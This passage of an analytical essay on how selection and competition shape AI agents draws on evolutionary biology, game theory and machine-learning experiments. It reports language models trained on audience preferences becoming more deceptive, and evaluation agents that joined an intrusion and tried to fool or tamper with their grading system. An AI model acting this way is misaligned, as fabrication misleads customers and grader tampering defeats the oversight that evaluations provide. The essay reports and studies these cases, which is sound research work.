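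The biological evidence that changing goals produce modularity is mixed. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, switching goals produce modules only at certain rates of change and can fail to do so in other types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in the required way. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity under any combination of settings. Goals that vary from place to place may work as well as goals that change over time. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* reports modular circuits where goals differed between places and local populations sometimes died out, and non-modular ones where a single goal applied everywhere without extinctions. That would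 matter for a market with many niches, even if each customer's preferences stayed the same.

### Success by proxy

A fixed measure can also track the wrong thing. Experimenters usually score a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people want. For instance, a shop wants satisfied customers, but a simulation may count only how many people buy.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another language model played 20 audience members with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned only from the messages that the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model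 to predict what the audience members thought of each message. Like selection among agents, this training keeps what wins by a fixed rule and drops what loses, but it happens within one model.

El and Zou summarize their results in three pairs of figures. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair aren't directly comparable, because the gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, while the harms are relative increases from low starting rates. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. The next table gives matched results for text feedback, with the share of messages that an automated check flagged for misrepresenting a product (in sales)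 or for disinformation (in the other two settings).

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

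Harm rose in five of the six rows, even though the prompts included instructions to be truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

The pattern also depends on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The experiment shows that competing for a proxy can make a model less honest in some cases. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable for sales pitches and less so for disinformation.

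El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in simulation. The proxy therefore predicted people's first impressions in one task, but these people did not receive the products. A buyer whose watch case turns out not to be silicone can return it, write a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalize fabrication. If those penalties affect the seller's earnings, they change the measure of success, and the simulated trend could slow or reverse. If they come too late or cost the seller too little, the fixed proxy was a reasonable model.

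The trained models also don't look like sellers that care only about winning. Such a seller would fabricate whenever it helped, but more than 92% of messages in every row of the table passed the check. The models had only one round of training, so we can't tell how much further they would have moved in the same direction with more.

Agents can also aim at the measure itself. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents each had a cybersecurity task with one measure of success, capturing a "flag" from a target program. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. It also documented refusals and restraint among agents given the same measure.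 Brennan and colleagues note that the incident does not show how the agents acquired this behavior.

### Pressures that hold steady

A fixed measure is sometimes realistic. Almost every owner prefers an agent that does the same work for less money, and this will probably stay true however much customers and regulators change. When two actions differ only in cost, p is close to 1 for the cheaper one, and the model predicts that nearly all surviving agents will take it. A simulation that charges for every token in every round imitates that part of a real economy fairly well.

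Steady pressure in one kind of situation does not necessarily affect behavior in others. In the 144-situation environment, the fastest-growing lineage never takes the task action in the 60 situations where humans never reward it. In the other 84, the lineage mixes the two actions. Real agents could likewise refuse to compromise on cost but vary in how they treat an angry customer.

A fixed measure of success can make agents more coherent if it includes cost, because a token costs the same in every task. Suppose an agent uses 2,000 tokens to prevent a $1 error in one department but won't use 500 to prevent a $1 error in another. By letting one error through in the first department, it could prevent four in the second with the same tokens. An owner who watches the total bill would tend to keep agents that avoid this waste, and so would favor a consistent exchange rate between tokens and errors,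 much like the one an observer could infer from Robert's hospital budget. This argument holds only for choices that show up in the owner's accounts.

A steady penalty on connections can also divide a system into parts. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks to perform well while keeping connection costs low. These networks became significantly more modular than networks evolved for performance alone, and they adapted more easily. In the small calculation, the result can depend on the type of penalty. Kashtan and colleagues penalized the size of the weights, which gave the mixture of ½ and ½ the lowest penalty. If each connection carried the same penalty instead, the unmixed solution would have the lower penalty because it needs one connection and the mixture needs two, so a fixed goal would favor keeping the inputs apart.

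## What do few rounds and few agents hide?

Even steady selection pressure takes time to change a population, and there must be enough agents for differences in success to outweigh luck. Most experiments on language-model agents run for too little time with too few agents. Time can mean either the number of steps in an agent's task or the number of generations over which a market removes and copies agents, and the two are easy to confuse.

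### Short tasks and sloppy agents

The reader's comment under Udell's *Agency and Coherence* is about task length. In its example, a careful agent takes 1 unit of time per step, while a sloppier one takes 0.99 but errs on 1% of steps. The sloppier agent has better than even odds of winning on tasks of up to 68 steps. If its error rate is 0.1%, that limit rises to 692 steps.

The result also depends on what the market pays for. Suppose that owners count finished work instead of races won. The sloppier agent gets through a task of n steps in 0.99n units of time and completes it without error with probability 0.99ⁿ. Its output of good work per unit of time is therefore

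0.99ⁿ / 0.99n = 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ / n,

against 1/n for the careful agent. The two agents tie on one-step tasks, and the careful agent is ahead on anything longer. At 68 steps, the sloppier agent wins just over half its races but completes only 51% as much good work.

If agents can repair their errors, the length of the task doesn't affect which agent is faster. When each repair takes c units of time, the sloppier agent averages 0.99 + 0.01c units a step, so it is faster than the careful agent whenever c is below 1. Long tasks therefore favor careful agents only where errors take long to repair or ruin the whole job.

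An agent's incoherence may show up only over a long task. The dean's three trades fit into a few minutes, but an agent that weighs money against delay differently in March and September wastes money only over a year of purchases.

### What 25 rounds can show

Suppose a trait gives agents a 1% advantage, meaning that they leave 1.01 copies for every copy that other agents leave. Each generation then multiplies the odds of the trait (agents with it divided by agents without it) by 1.01. After 25 generations the odds have grown by a factor of only 1.28. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, they must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes

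ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924 generations.

Larger advantages work much faster:

| Advantage per generation | Share after 25 generations, starting from 1% | Generations to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 924 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 96 |
| 20% | 49% | 50 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 23 |

A trait needs an advantage of about 44% to spread from rare to nearly universal in 25 generations. A weaker trait might have enough time to spread in a real market. If it needs 924 generations, that would take 77 years at one generation a month, but only two and a half years at one a day.

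Each round also replaced much less than a full generation of agents. In the accuracy market of Pilgrim and colleagues, an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round, or about 18 over a run, which is fewer than the 20 agents the market began with. The token market had about 50 replacements, so its population turned over two and a half times. Both markets still changed a great deal because the differences in profit were enormous. An agent that always answered wrongly in the accuracy market lost 400 units a round and was bankrupt by the third round.

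Bankruptcy could not remove agents with smaller losses. Agents began with 1,000 units, so one that lost 40 a round would have nothing left after 25 rounds but would still be in business. In the token market, such an agent would write 140 tokens per answer. Agents that wrote fewer were no safer from bankruptcy, which may partly explain why the average was still 160 tokens when the experiment stopped, even though the program was more likely to copy the most profitable agents. Losses from incoherence could be far smaller. If an otherwise break-even agent starts with $1,000 and loses an average of 6 cents a job to schemes like the dean's, it can do more than 16,000 jobs before it fails.

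### Selection that rewards early gains

Short runs can also point in the wrong direction. The best evidence comes from population-based training, in which weak networks copy the weights and settings of strong ones. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, explain why selecting networks on short-term results is a problem. One setting is the learning rate, which controls how much a network's weights change at each update. Lowering it usually improves a network's score at once, so networks that lower it early win the next comparison and spread. But their weights can then no longer move far, and they end up with mediocre solutions. Good hand-written schedules keep the rate high for much of the training.

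Dalibard and Jaderberg tested this on ImageNet, a standard photo-labeling task, by retraining networks from scratch with the schedules each method had found. The schedules from ordinary population-based training gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Their own method reached 76.5%. It divides the population into groups, only one of which competes on current scores. Networks in the other groups compete on how quickly their copies improve when trained with the settings of a more short-sighted group. This relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

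A short experiment can make selection look helpful when a longer one would show the opposite. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) later compared training with and without selection in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, using 32 agents at a time to control simulated bodies. In one condition, the worst quarter copied the best quarter every million steps. In the other, which they call random search, each agent kept its randomly chosen settings and copied no others. On a walking task, the population under selection led by 3,822 points to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, it trailed by 3,870 to 7,005, and selection was behind on four of the five tasks.

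Doulazmi and colleagues trace the failure partly to settings, as Dalibard and Jaderberg did, and partly to a loss of diversity. Selection sometimes fell behind even when every agent had the same fixed settings and only weights could spread, because the population filled up with near-copies of whichever agent had been ahead early. Comparing agents less often usually helped, but the best interval differed from task to task, so they ran four groups in parallel, which compared agents every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively, and let agents move between groups. This version scored 9,545 on the walking task and finished first on all five tasks.

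Selection on intermediate results doesn't always backfire. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained populations of eight copies of a language model and compared them with eight independent runs using the same amount of computing. Under their lenient removal rule, a copy is at risk only if it is in the bottom quarter, and it adopts another's weights only if it trails the leader by a wide margin. The population did better on all four sets of tasks. On logic puzzles, its average accuracy was 77.6% against 75.4% for the independent runs when the initial settings were good, and 76.4% against 40.9% when they were poor. The learning rate rose early and fell later without collapsing. The main comparisons leave out the original, harsher method, so we can't tell how much of this success came from leniency.

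In a simulated market of AI agents, the interval between comparisons matters as well as the length of the run. If owners review their agents every month, the simulation should use monthly reviews too, even if they are short-sighted. But it must run for much longer than a month to show what happens to the early winners. An agent that spends its first weeks building up records and a reputation could lose under monthly reviews but win under yearly ones.

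### A trait that took 31,000 generations

Some traits take a long time to appear. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. They feed on glucose, but their liquid also contains plenty of citrate, which this species normally can't take in when oxygen is present. According to the original report, quoted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*, each population went through billions of mutations without evolving the ability to use citrate. After about 31,000 generations, one population gained that ability.

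Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues report in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* that the bacteria first needed a mutation that improved their use of acetate, a waste product, and happened to make growth on citrate worthwhile. Then a duplicated stretch of DNA switched on a dormant gene for bringing citrate into the cell. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the ability to grow on citrate also had to wait until competition subsided. While large improvements in other traits were still common, bacteria that were slightly better at using citrate would have lost to bacteria with those improvements. Once the new trait took hold, the population grew several-fold, but bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived alongside the new type for another 10,000 generations. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the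 trait by generation 70,000.

Repeating an experiment is no sure protection against missing a trait like this. If each population has a 1 in 12 chance of evolving it, ten runs will all miss it with probability (11/12)¹⁰, or 42%, even if each lasts 70,000 generations. (The 1 in 12 is a rough guess, since it comes from a single success.)

Microbiologists disagree about why citrate use took so long to evolve in Lenski's experiment. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) report that their group got citrate users from another strain of *E. coli* within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only food. With both foods present, moving the bacteria to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day produced citrate users in a week or two. They attribute the long wait to Lenski's daily schedule and to his strain, which has a broken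 gene that is intact in the other strain. Lenski and others reply that these experiments are irrelevant to what happened in his.

The same ability took a hundred generations or tens of thousands to evolve, depending on the strain and the selection. So if coherent agents fail to appear in a 25-round market, we learn very little about whether they would appear in a longer one, or in one where consistency was the only way to make money.

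### What early data can predict

Lenski's experiment also provides the best evidence on the other side. Michael Wiser and colleagues measured how well the bacteria competed against their ancestor over tens of thousands of generations, and fitted two curves to the results. Fitness levels off at 1 + a in the hyperbola, 1 + at/(t + b), but keeps rising ever more slowly, with no ceiling, in the power law, (bt + 1)ᵃ. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola underestimated later gains, but the power law predicted them accurately. The Scientist's *Constant Evolution* reports a follow-up at 60,000 generations, in which the gains were larger than even the power law predicted and the populations were improving at different rates.

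So early data can forecast how successful a population will become. They did not forecast what kind of organism would succeed, because the curve up to generation 20,000 showed no sign of citrate use. The arithmetic markets might likewise let a researcher forecast profit in round 100, but not whether the agents earning it have one goal or several. Claims about an endpoint need caution too, since one of the two curves implies a limit to improvement and the other doesn't. The bacterial forecast also drew on 20,000 generations of data, far more than 25 rounds provide.

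### Luck in small populations

Even without selection, some lineages die out and others spread by chance. In the neutral condition of Pilgrim and colleagues, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding agents still had descendants in the last round. In the accuracy market, the average was 5.1 after only about 18 replacements, compared with about 50 in the neutral condition, so selection in that market was removing lineages faster than chance would.

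The Moran process from the attitude experiments, which replaces one agent at a time, gives an exact measure of how luck and advantage combine. Suppose a population of N agents contains i mutants, each of which is r times as likely to reproduce as an ordinary agent. The next change in the number of mutants is then r times as likely to be a gain as a loss. If xᵢ is the probability that i mutants eventually take over, it follows that

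xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) / r.

Each extra mutant therefore adds 1/r times as much to the chance of takeover as the one before. Since x₀ is 0 and the additions must sum to 1, a single mutant takes over, or "fixes", with probability

x₁ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ).

When r is 1, this becomes the neutral baseline of 1/N. The next table shows the results for small advantages and disadvantages.

| Number of agents | 1% advantage | No effect | 1% disadvantage |
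|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.1% | Less than one in a million |

A useful trait, a useless one and a slightly harmful one are almost equally likely to take over a population of 20 agents. In a population of 1,000, the useful trait is ten times as likely to take over as the useless one, and the harmful one has practically no chance. If half the agents have the useful trait at the start, it takes over 52.5% of the time in the small population and 99.3% of the time in the large one. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs random drift when the trait's advantage multiplied by the number of agents is well above 1. For 20 agents, that means an advantage well above 5%.

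Repeating the experiment helps, but slowly. A researcher would need about 13,000 runs to have an 80% chance of telling 5.5% from 5% in a one-sided test at the usual threshold. With 1,000 agents, about 300 runs would be enough. Zúñiga Bolívar's tournaments, with 12 agents and 500 runs per combination, can detect large effects, such as the failure of aggressive agents under most prompts. But if 4 of the 12 agents start with an attitude, a 1% advantage would raise its winning rate from 33.3% to only 34.7%, and chance alone moves a rate based on 500 runs by about 2 points.

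Large populations also produce more mutants. If each agent is equally likely to produce one, 1,000 agents produce fifty times as many as 20 do, and traits with a 1% advantage take over about nine times as often. Larger populations also help in population-based training. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the problems of small populations in training agents for Atari games quickly disappeared as the population grew. Doulazmi and colleagues saw a clear improvement between 16 and 32 agents and less improvement beyond that.

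### Extortion and generosity

In the cases discussed so far, a larger population only made the better trait more likely to win, but it can also change which trait is better. The standard example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points that Payne and Alloui-Cros used in their tournaments.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in this game can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to take the larger share of any gain over the 1 point for mutual defection. For example, it can make its gain twice its opponent's by cooperating with probability 8/9 after both have cooperated, 1/2 after only it has, 1/3 after only its opponent has, and 0 after neither has. A generous player takes the larger share of any shortfall from the 3 points for mutual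 cooperation. It can make its shortfall twice its opponent's by cooperating with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 in the same four cases.

These rules fix the average score per move in every pairing:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner scores | 1 | 2.33 |
| Generous player scores | 1.67 | 3 |

The extortioner wins every match against a generous player. But if N agents all play one another, the average generous player's score minus the average extortioner's works out as

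(2/3) · (N − 3) / (N − 1),

however many there are of each. With two agents, the extortioner is ahead by 0.67 points. With three, they tie. With 20, the generous players are ahead by 0.60. In a population of two, an extortioner's only rival is its victim, so beating the opponent is the same as beating the population. In a larger one, extortioners spend part of their time getting 1 point from each other while generous players get 3.

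In *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (2013) reached the same conclusion for evolving populations. Extortioners compete successfully in very small populations, but in larger ones they mostly help cooperation get started and then disappear. In *From extortion to generosity*, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013) showed that generous strategies can replace uncooperative ones of the same kind, and resist being replaced, in all but the smallest populations.

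For this pair, a simulation with 12 or 20 agents is large enough to get the direction right. Error is more likely to come from a real market being smaller than the simulation. If only two delivery firms serve a town and customers choose the better one, an agent gains as much by making its rival worse off as by doing its own job better.

### 512 users and 2,000 generations

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* goes much further than the other experiments in both time and numbers. It follows 512 simulated users for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs of each condition. Users differ in which of three models they use and in whether they ask it to be selfish or to serve the group, which makes six combinations. In each generation, a user copies a random peer's combination with probability

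1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is fairly weak selection. A user copies a peer who did better by 0.1 with a probability of 52.5%, and one who did worse by 0.1 with a probability of 47.5%. At that strength, a combination with a steady lead of 0.01 would need about 1,840 generations to go from 1% to 99% of users. So 2,000 generations is not excessive, and 25 would have shown almost nothing.

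The assistants play in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, contributions grow and the group shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, the assistants harvest a resource that regrows. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

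| Game | Users serving the group, groups of 4 | Users serving the group, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish users dominate in large groups, and the outcome is poor for everyone. Larger groups still carried the greater risk in repeat experiments with selection four times weaker and four times stronger.

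This is compatible with the work on extortion, where small numbers favor the nastier strategy, because these experiments vary the size of the group that plays together while the number of users competing to be copied stays at 512. A group of four will sometimes consist entirely of cooperative assistants, and their high payoffs then attract imitators from the whole population. In a population of three extortioners and generous players, there is no one outside the game to imitate them. A simulation therefore has to match two numbers in a real market: how many agents deal with one another at a time, and how many compete for the same customers. Because the population never varied, we can't tell from these experiments what 20 users would have done.

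It does offer some evidence about endpoints. In the shared-resource game with groups of 4, an average of 43% of users ended up with a cooperative Gemini assistant and 41% with a selfish one over 100 runs. The two attitudes apparently still coexisted within runs after 2,000 generations of selection, helped a little by random mutation. The standard errors are only 1 and 2 percentage points, and they would be about 5 if each run had ended with nearly everyone on one side. The researchers call their analysis structural rather than predictive, since it describes where imitation leads and not how long a real market would take to get there.

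### How many agents are really competing?

Drift could matter even if companies run millions of copies of AI agents. The formula for fixation uses the number of agents that vary and compete independently, and copies of the same agent don't. Similarly, Pilgrim and colleagues observed 1,751 agents but based their main tests on ten runs per condition, because related agents resemble one another.

Biologists use the term "effective population size" for the size of an idealized population in which drift would be as strong as it is in the real one. It can be far below the headcount, especially if numbers fluctuate. Over several generations, the effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes in each:

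Nₑ = t / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/Nₜ).

In an invented case, a million agents compete for nine generations, and in the tenth a developer replaces them all with copies of one of five candidate models. The effective population size over the ten generations is 10 / (0.000009 + 0.2), or about 50. Nearly all the drift comes from the one generation in which five candidates competed. Chance would largely determine whether a trait with a 1% advantage spread in this population, despite its million members.

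Uneven copying has a similar effect. Suppose 100,000 shops choose their agents' prompts from templates, and 1% of the existing prompts are copied 100 times each while the rest are not copied. The number of agents stays the same, but the variance in the number of copies per prompt is 99. The effective population size is roughly the number of agents divided by that variance, or about 1,000.

The right number of competitors to simulate also depends on where a trait comes from. If an agent's consistency comes mostly from its base model's training, the competitors are the base models, and there are only a few. All copies of a model share its faults, so a single shock can eliminate every copy. If consistency depends more on the prompt, or on whether the agent keeps a log of the offers it has turned down, thousands of set-ups may be competing, and small advantages are more likely to affect the outcome.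 The arithmetic markets used twenty prompts on a single model, which is too few to represent competition among prompts and doesn't represent competition among models at all.

Researchers could estimate the effective size from records of which set-up each firm copied and when, much as Pilgrim and colleagues traced their lineages. They could also run the same prompts on several models, and several prompts on the same model, in the laboratory and measure how often the choices form cycles. If the rate changed mainly with the model, the relevant population would be a handful of models, however many copies were in use.

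## What is lost when nothing new can appear?

Adding more rounds or agents can't help an experiment find something that its rules make impossible. An arithmetic seller can only submit a number, so even a million rounds would not produce one that forged receipts.

Most selection experiments are closed in this way. Researchers list the possible actions, resources and roles before the first round. Agents in the donor game decide how much to give, but they can't form a cartel. The contests between attitudes include only three attitudes. Closed lists let researchers work out how often each attitude would win by luck. But an endpoint claim, such as "only coherent maximizers will be left", covers every kind of agent that could enter, while an experiment with three kinds can show only which of them does best against the other two.

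### What makes a system open-ended

Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new kinds of agents, strategies and challenges without limit. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the idea precise by adding an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both:

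- novel, meaning that some later item is always harder to predict (for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]);
- learnable, meaning that seeing more items makes any given later item easier to predict (E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T).

A television showing random static soon stops being novel, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, each channel may be a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next, so the output isn't learnable.

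A system can also be open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that trained on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world. That set of tasks was large but finite, and AdA's new abilities began to tail off after about a month.

An older test comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) use three statistics to sort systems into those with no adaptive activity, bounded activity or unbounded activity: the diversity of a system's components, how much new adaptive activity appears, and how much accumulates. For comparison, they ran a "shadow" of one simulation with random selection, much like the neutral condition in the arithmetic markets. They argued that no known artificial system matched the unbounded activity in the fossil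 record. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley then built toy models that passed the test, and took their "underwhelming" success as a sign that the test was missing something.

### Why no strategy is final

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that seems to have won can be displaced when new strategies enter. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone plays it, any rare alternative does worse. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy (a fixed rule without randomness) meets this condition if every strategy may enter. That includes tit for tat, the winner of Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

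*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a route out of cooperation and another one back. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and matches of uncertain length that average 10 rounds, they work like this:

1. Everyone plays tit for tat and earns 30 points a match.
2. Some players start to cooperate unconditionally. They also earn 30, so selection doesn't remove them, and their share can grow by drift.
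3. A player that always defects earns 14 against tit for tat but 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Once cooperators exceed 44% of the population, a rare defector averages more than 30. If tit for tat has become rare enough, defectors take over.
4. Everyone now defects and earns 10. A suspicious version of tit for tat, which defects first and then copies, also earns 10 and can spread by drift.
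5. A player that cooperates for two rounds and then copies earns 27 against the suspicious version and about 8 against a defector. Once the suspicious version exceeds about 10% of the population, this newcomer averages more than 10, and cooperation returns.

Defectors could not have invaded tit for tat directly, because a harmless strategy had to spread first. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that such an indirect route leads out of every equilibrium if matches are likely enough to continue. In its simulations, which put no limit on the complexity of a strategy, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500. Researchers can easily miss the cycle by stopping early. In one 1993 study, cooperation emerged among defectors, but the simulation ran for too few generations to show whether it would collapse.

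The contests between attitudes allowed only the first part of this sequence. Neutral and cooperative strategies could displace each other by drift, but each run ended when only one attitude was left, so no new defector could appear and take advantage.

More intelligent agents would not escape the cycle, because the result covers every deterministic rule for choosing the next move from the history of moves, including any that a coherent maximizer might follow. However, the result is only about how agents behave. Each newcomer could itself be a maximizer with different beliefs or a different goal, so the result rules out a final strategy but leaves open whether there is a final kind of agent.

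According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), however, a pure strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake. Mistakes create situations that would otherwise never arise, so strategies that earn the same without mistakes may earn different amounts with them. Real agents make mistakes, so the instability is less certain in practice. But both unconditional defection and a modified tit for tat can be stable under these conditions, so the theory still doesn't predict a single endpoint.

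### Parasites that nobody planned

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) complained that most evolutionary simulations select among predefined genes using predefined criteria, and called them "dead ended, not alive". In his own system, Tierra, small programs copy themselves inside a block of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program that could only reproduce.

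In Tierra, programs compete for memory and processor time, and random bit flips create variation. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, especially old ones and those that make many errors. Programs earn no points for completing tasks, so a program's success depends on how well it copies itself and avoids deletion among the other programs present.

Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes the programs that evolved:

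| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbor's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Persists alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself and makes parasites' processors copy it too |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when next to similar programs |
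| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures control as they pass it along |

In Tierra, a single flipped bit could produce a parasite. The change made a program miscalculate its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying code. The offspring could still reproduce because Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code, but not overwrite it.

Parasites evolved in Tierra without anyone writing the role into it, and the dean could appear in an open market the same way. The defenses that evolved against parasites were narrow. The 79-instruction hosts resisted one parasite but then had to live with another. Selection also didn't always favor self-sufficiency, since the social programs needed neighbors to reproduce. When Ray put the ancestor and its first parasite together, they coexisted indefinitely.

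Tierra could also look settled when it wasn't. In several long runs, programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within 1 or 2 million executed instructions.

### Rewarded tasks and accumulating rivals

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, Avida, which gave each program private memory and rewarded programs for performing logic tasks. A simple logic task would be to output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Programs evolved to perform complex tasks, so a designer's rewards can lead to methods that the designer didn't supply. But private memory prevents the trick that Tierra's first parasites used, and a program gains nothing from performing a useful task that the designer didn't think to reward.

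Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the company Sakana AI, built a system that falls between Tierra and Avida because its goal is fixed but the number of opponents keeps growing. Their programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share 8,000 memory cells and try to make each other crash. At every step, the surviving warriors split a fixed reward, so a warrior gains by surviving longer and by eliminating others.

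In each round, the system evolves a new warrior to do well against all the earlier winners together. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, produces candidates by rewriting existing warriors. The system sorts the candidates by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each category. This stops the search from filling up with near-copies of an early leader.

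As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 fixed, human-written opponents. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%.

The researchers then ran the full system 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior, and tested the winners against 317 human warriors that had played no part in selecting them. On average, later winners beat or tied more of these warriors. One evolved warrior beat 80.1% and tied another 4.4%. The changing opposition therefore pushed warriors toward general ability.

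Separate runs also converged, but only weakly. Competition made their winners perform more alike against the human warriors, while their code remained as varied as before. The trend appears only in the combined data from many runs, and if it continues at the fitted rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Each run slows partly because each new winner is a smaller share of a growing list of opponents, but that doesn't explain why runs with different starting points became more alike.

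When new warriors faced the ten previous winners instead of only the latest one, the number of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A fell by 77%. In a real market, though, old opponents may disappear. If a type of fraud dies out and firms stop checking for it, agents that are vulnerable to it can spread again.

Digital Red Queen is also less open than a real arms race. Earlier winners never change, so they cannot adapt to the newest warrior the way Tierra's parasites adapted to resistant hosts. As a next step, Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve together.

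### Open methods and fixed tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied selection to coding agents that edit their own software. The experiment started with one agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked a parent from an archive. The parent examined its own test results, proposed an improvement and rewrote its code to produce a new agent. The underlying language model stayed the same.

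The new agent then takes a coding benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to reproduce. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on one benchmark, SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another, Polyglot. The agents' inventions included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and chose the best.

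The agents can use almost any method, because they are written in Python, which can express any computation. But they can't change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmarks that define success. Zhang and colleagues say that a true open-ended process would let the tasks evolve as well. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classes the system as breeder selection, in which people set the criteria, and the fixed benchmarks support that reading. Some later systems let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls these systems "fully open-ended", which seems too strong for any system in which people still choose the tests.

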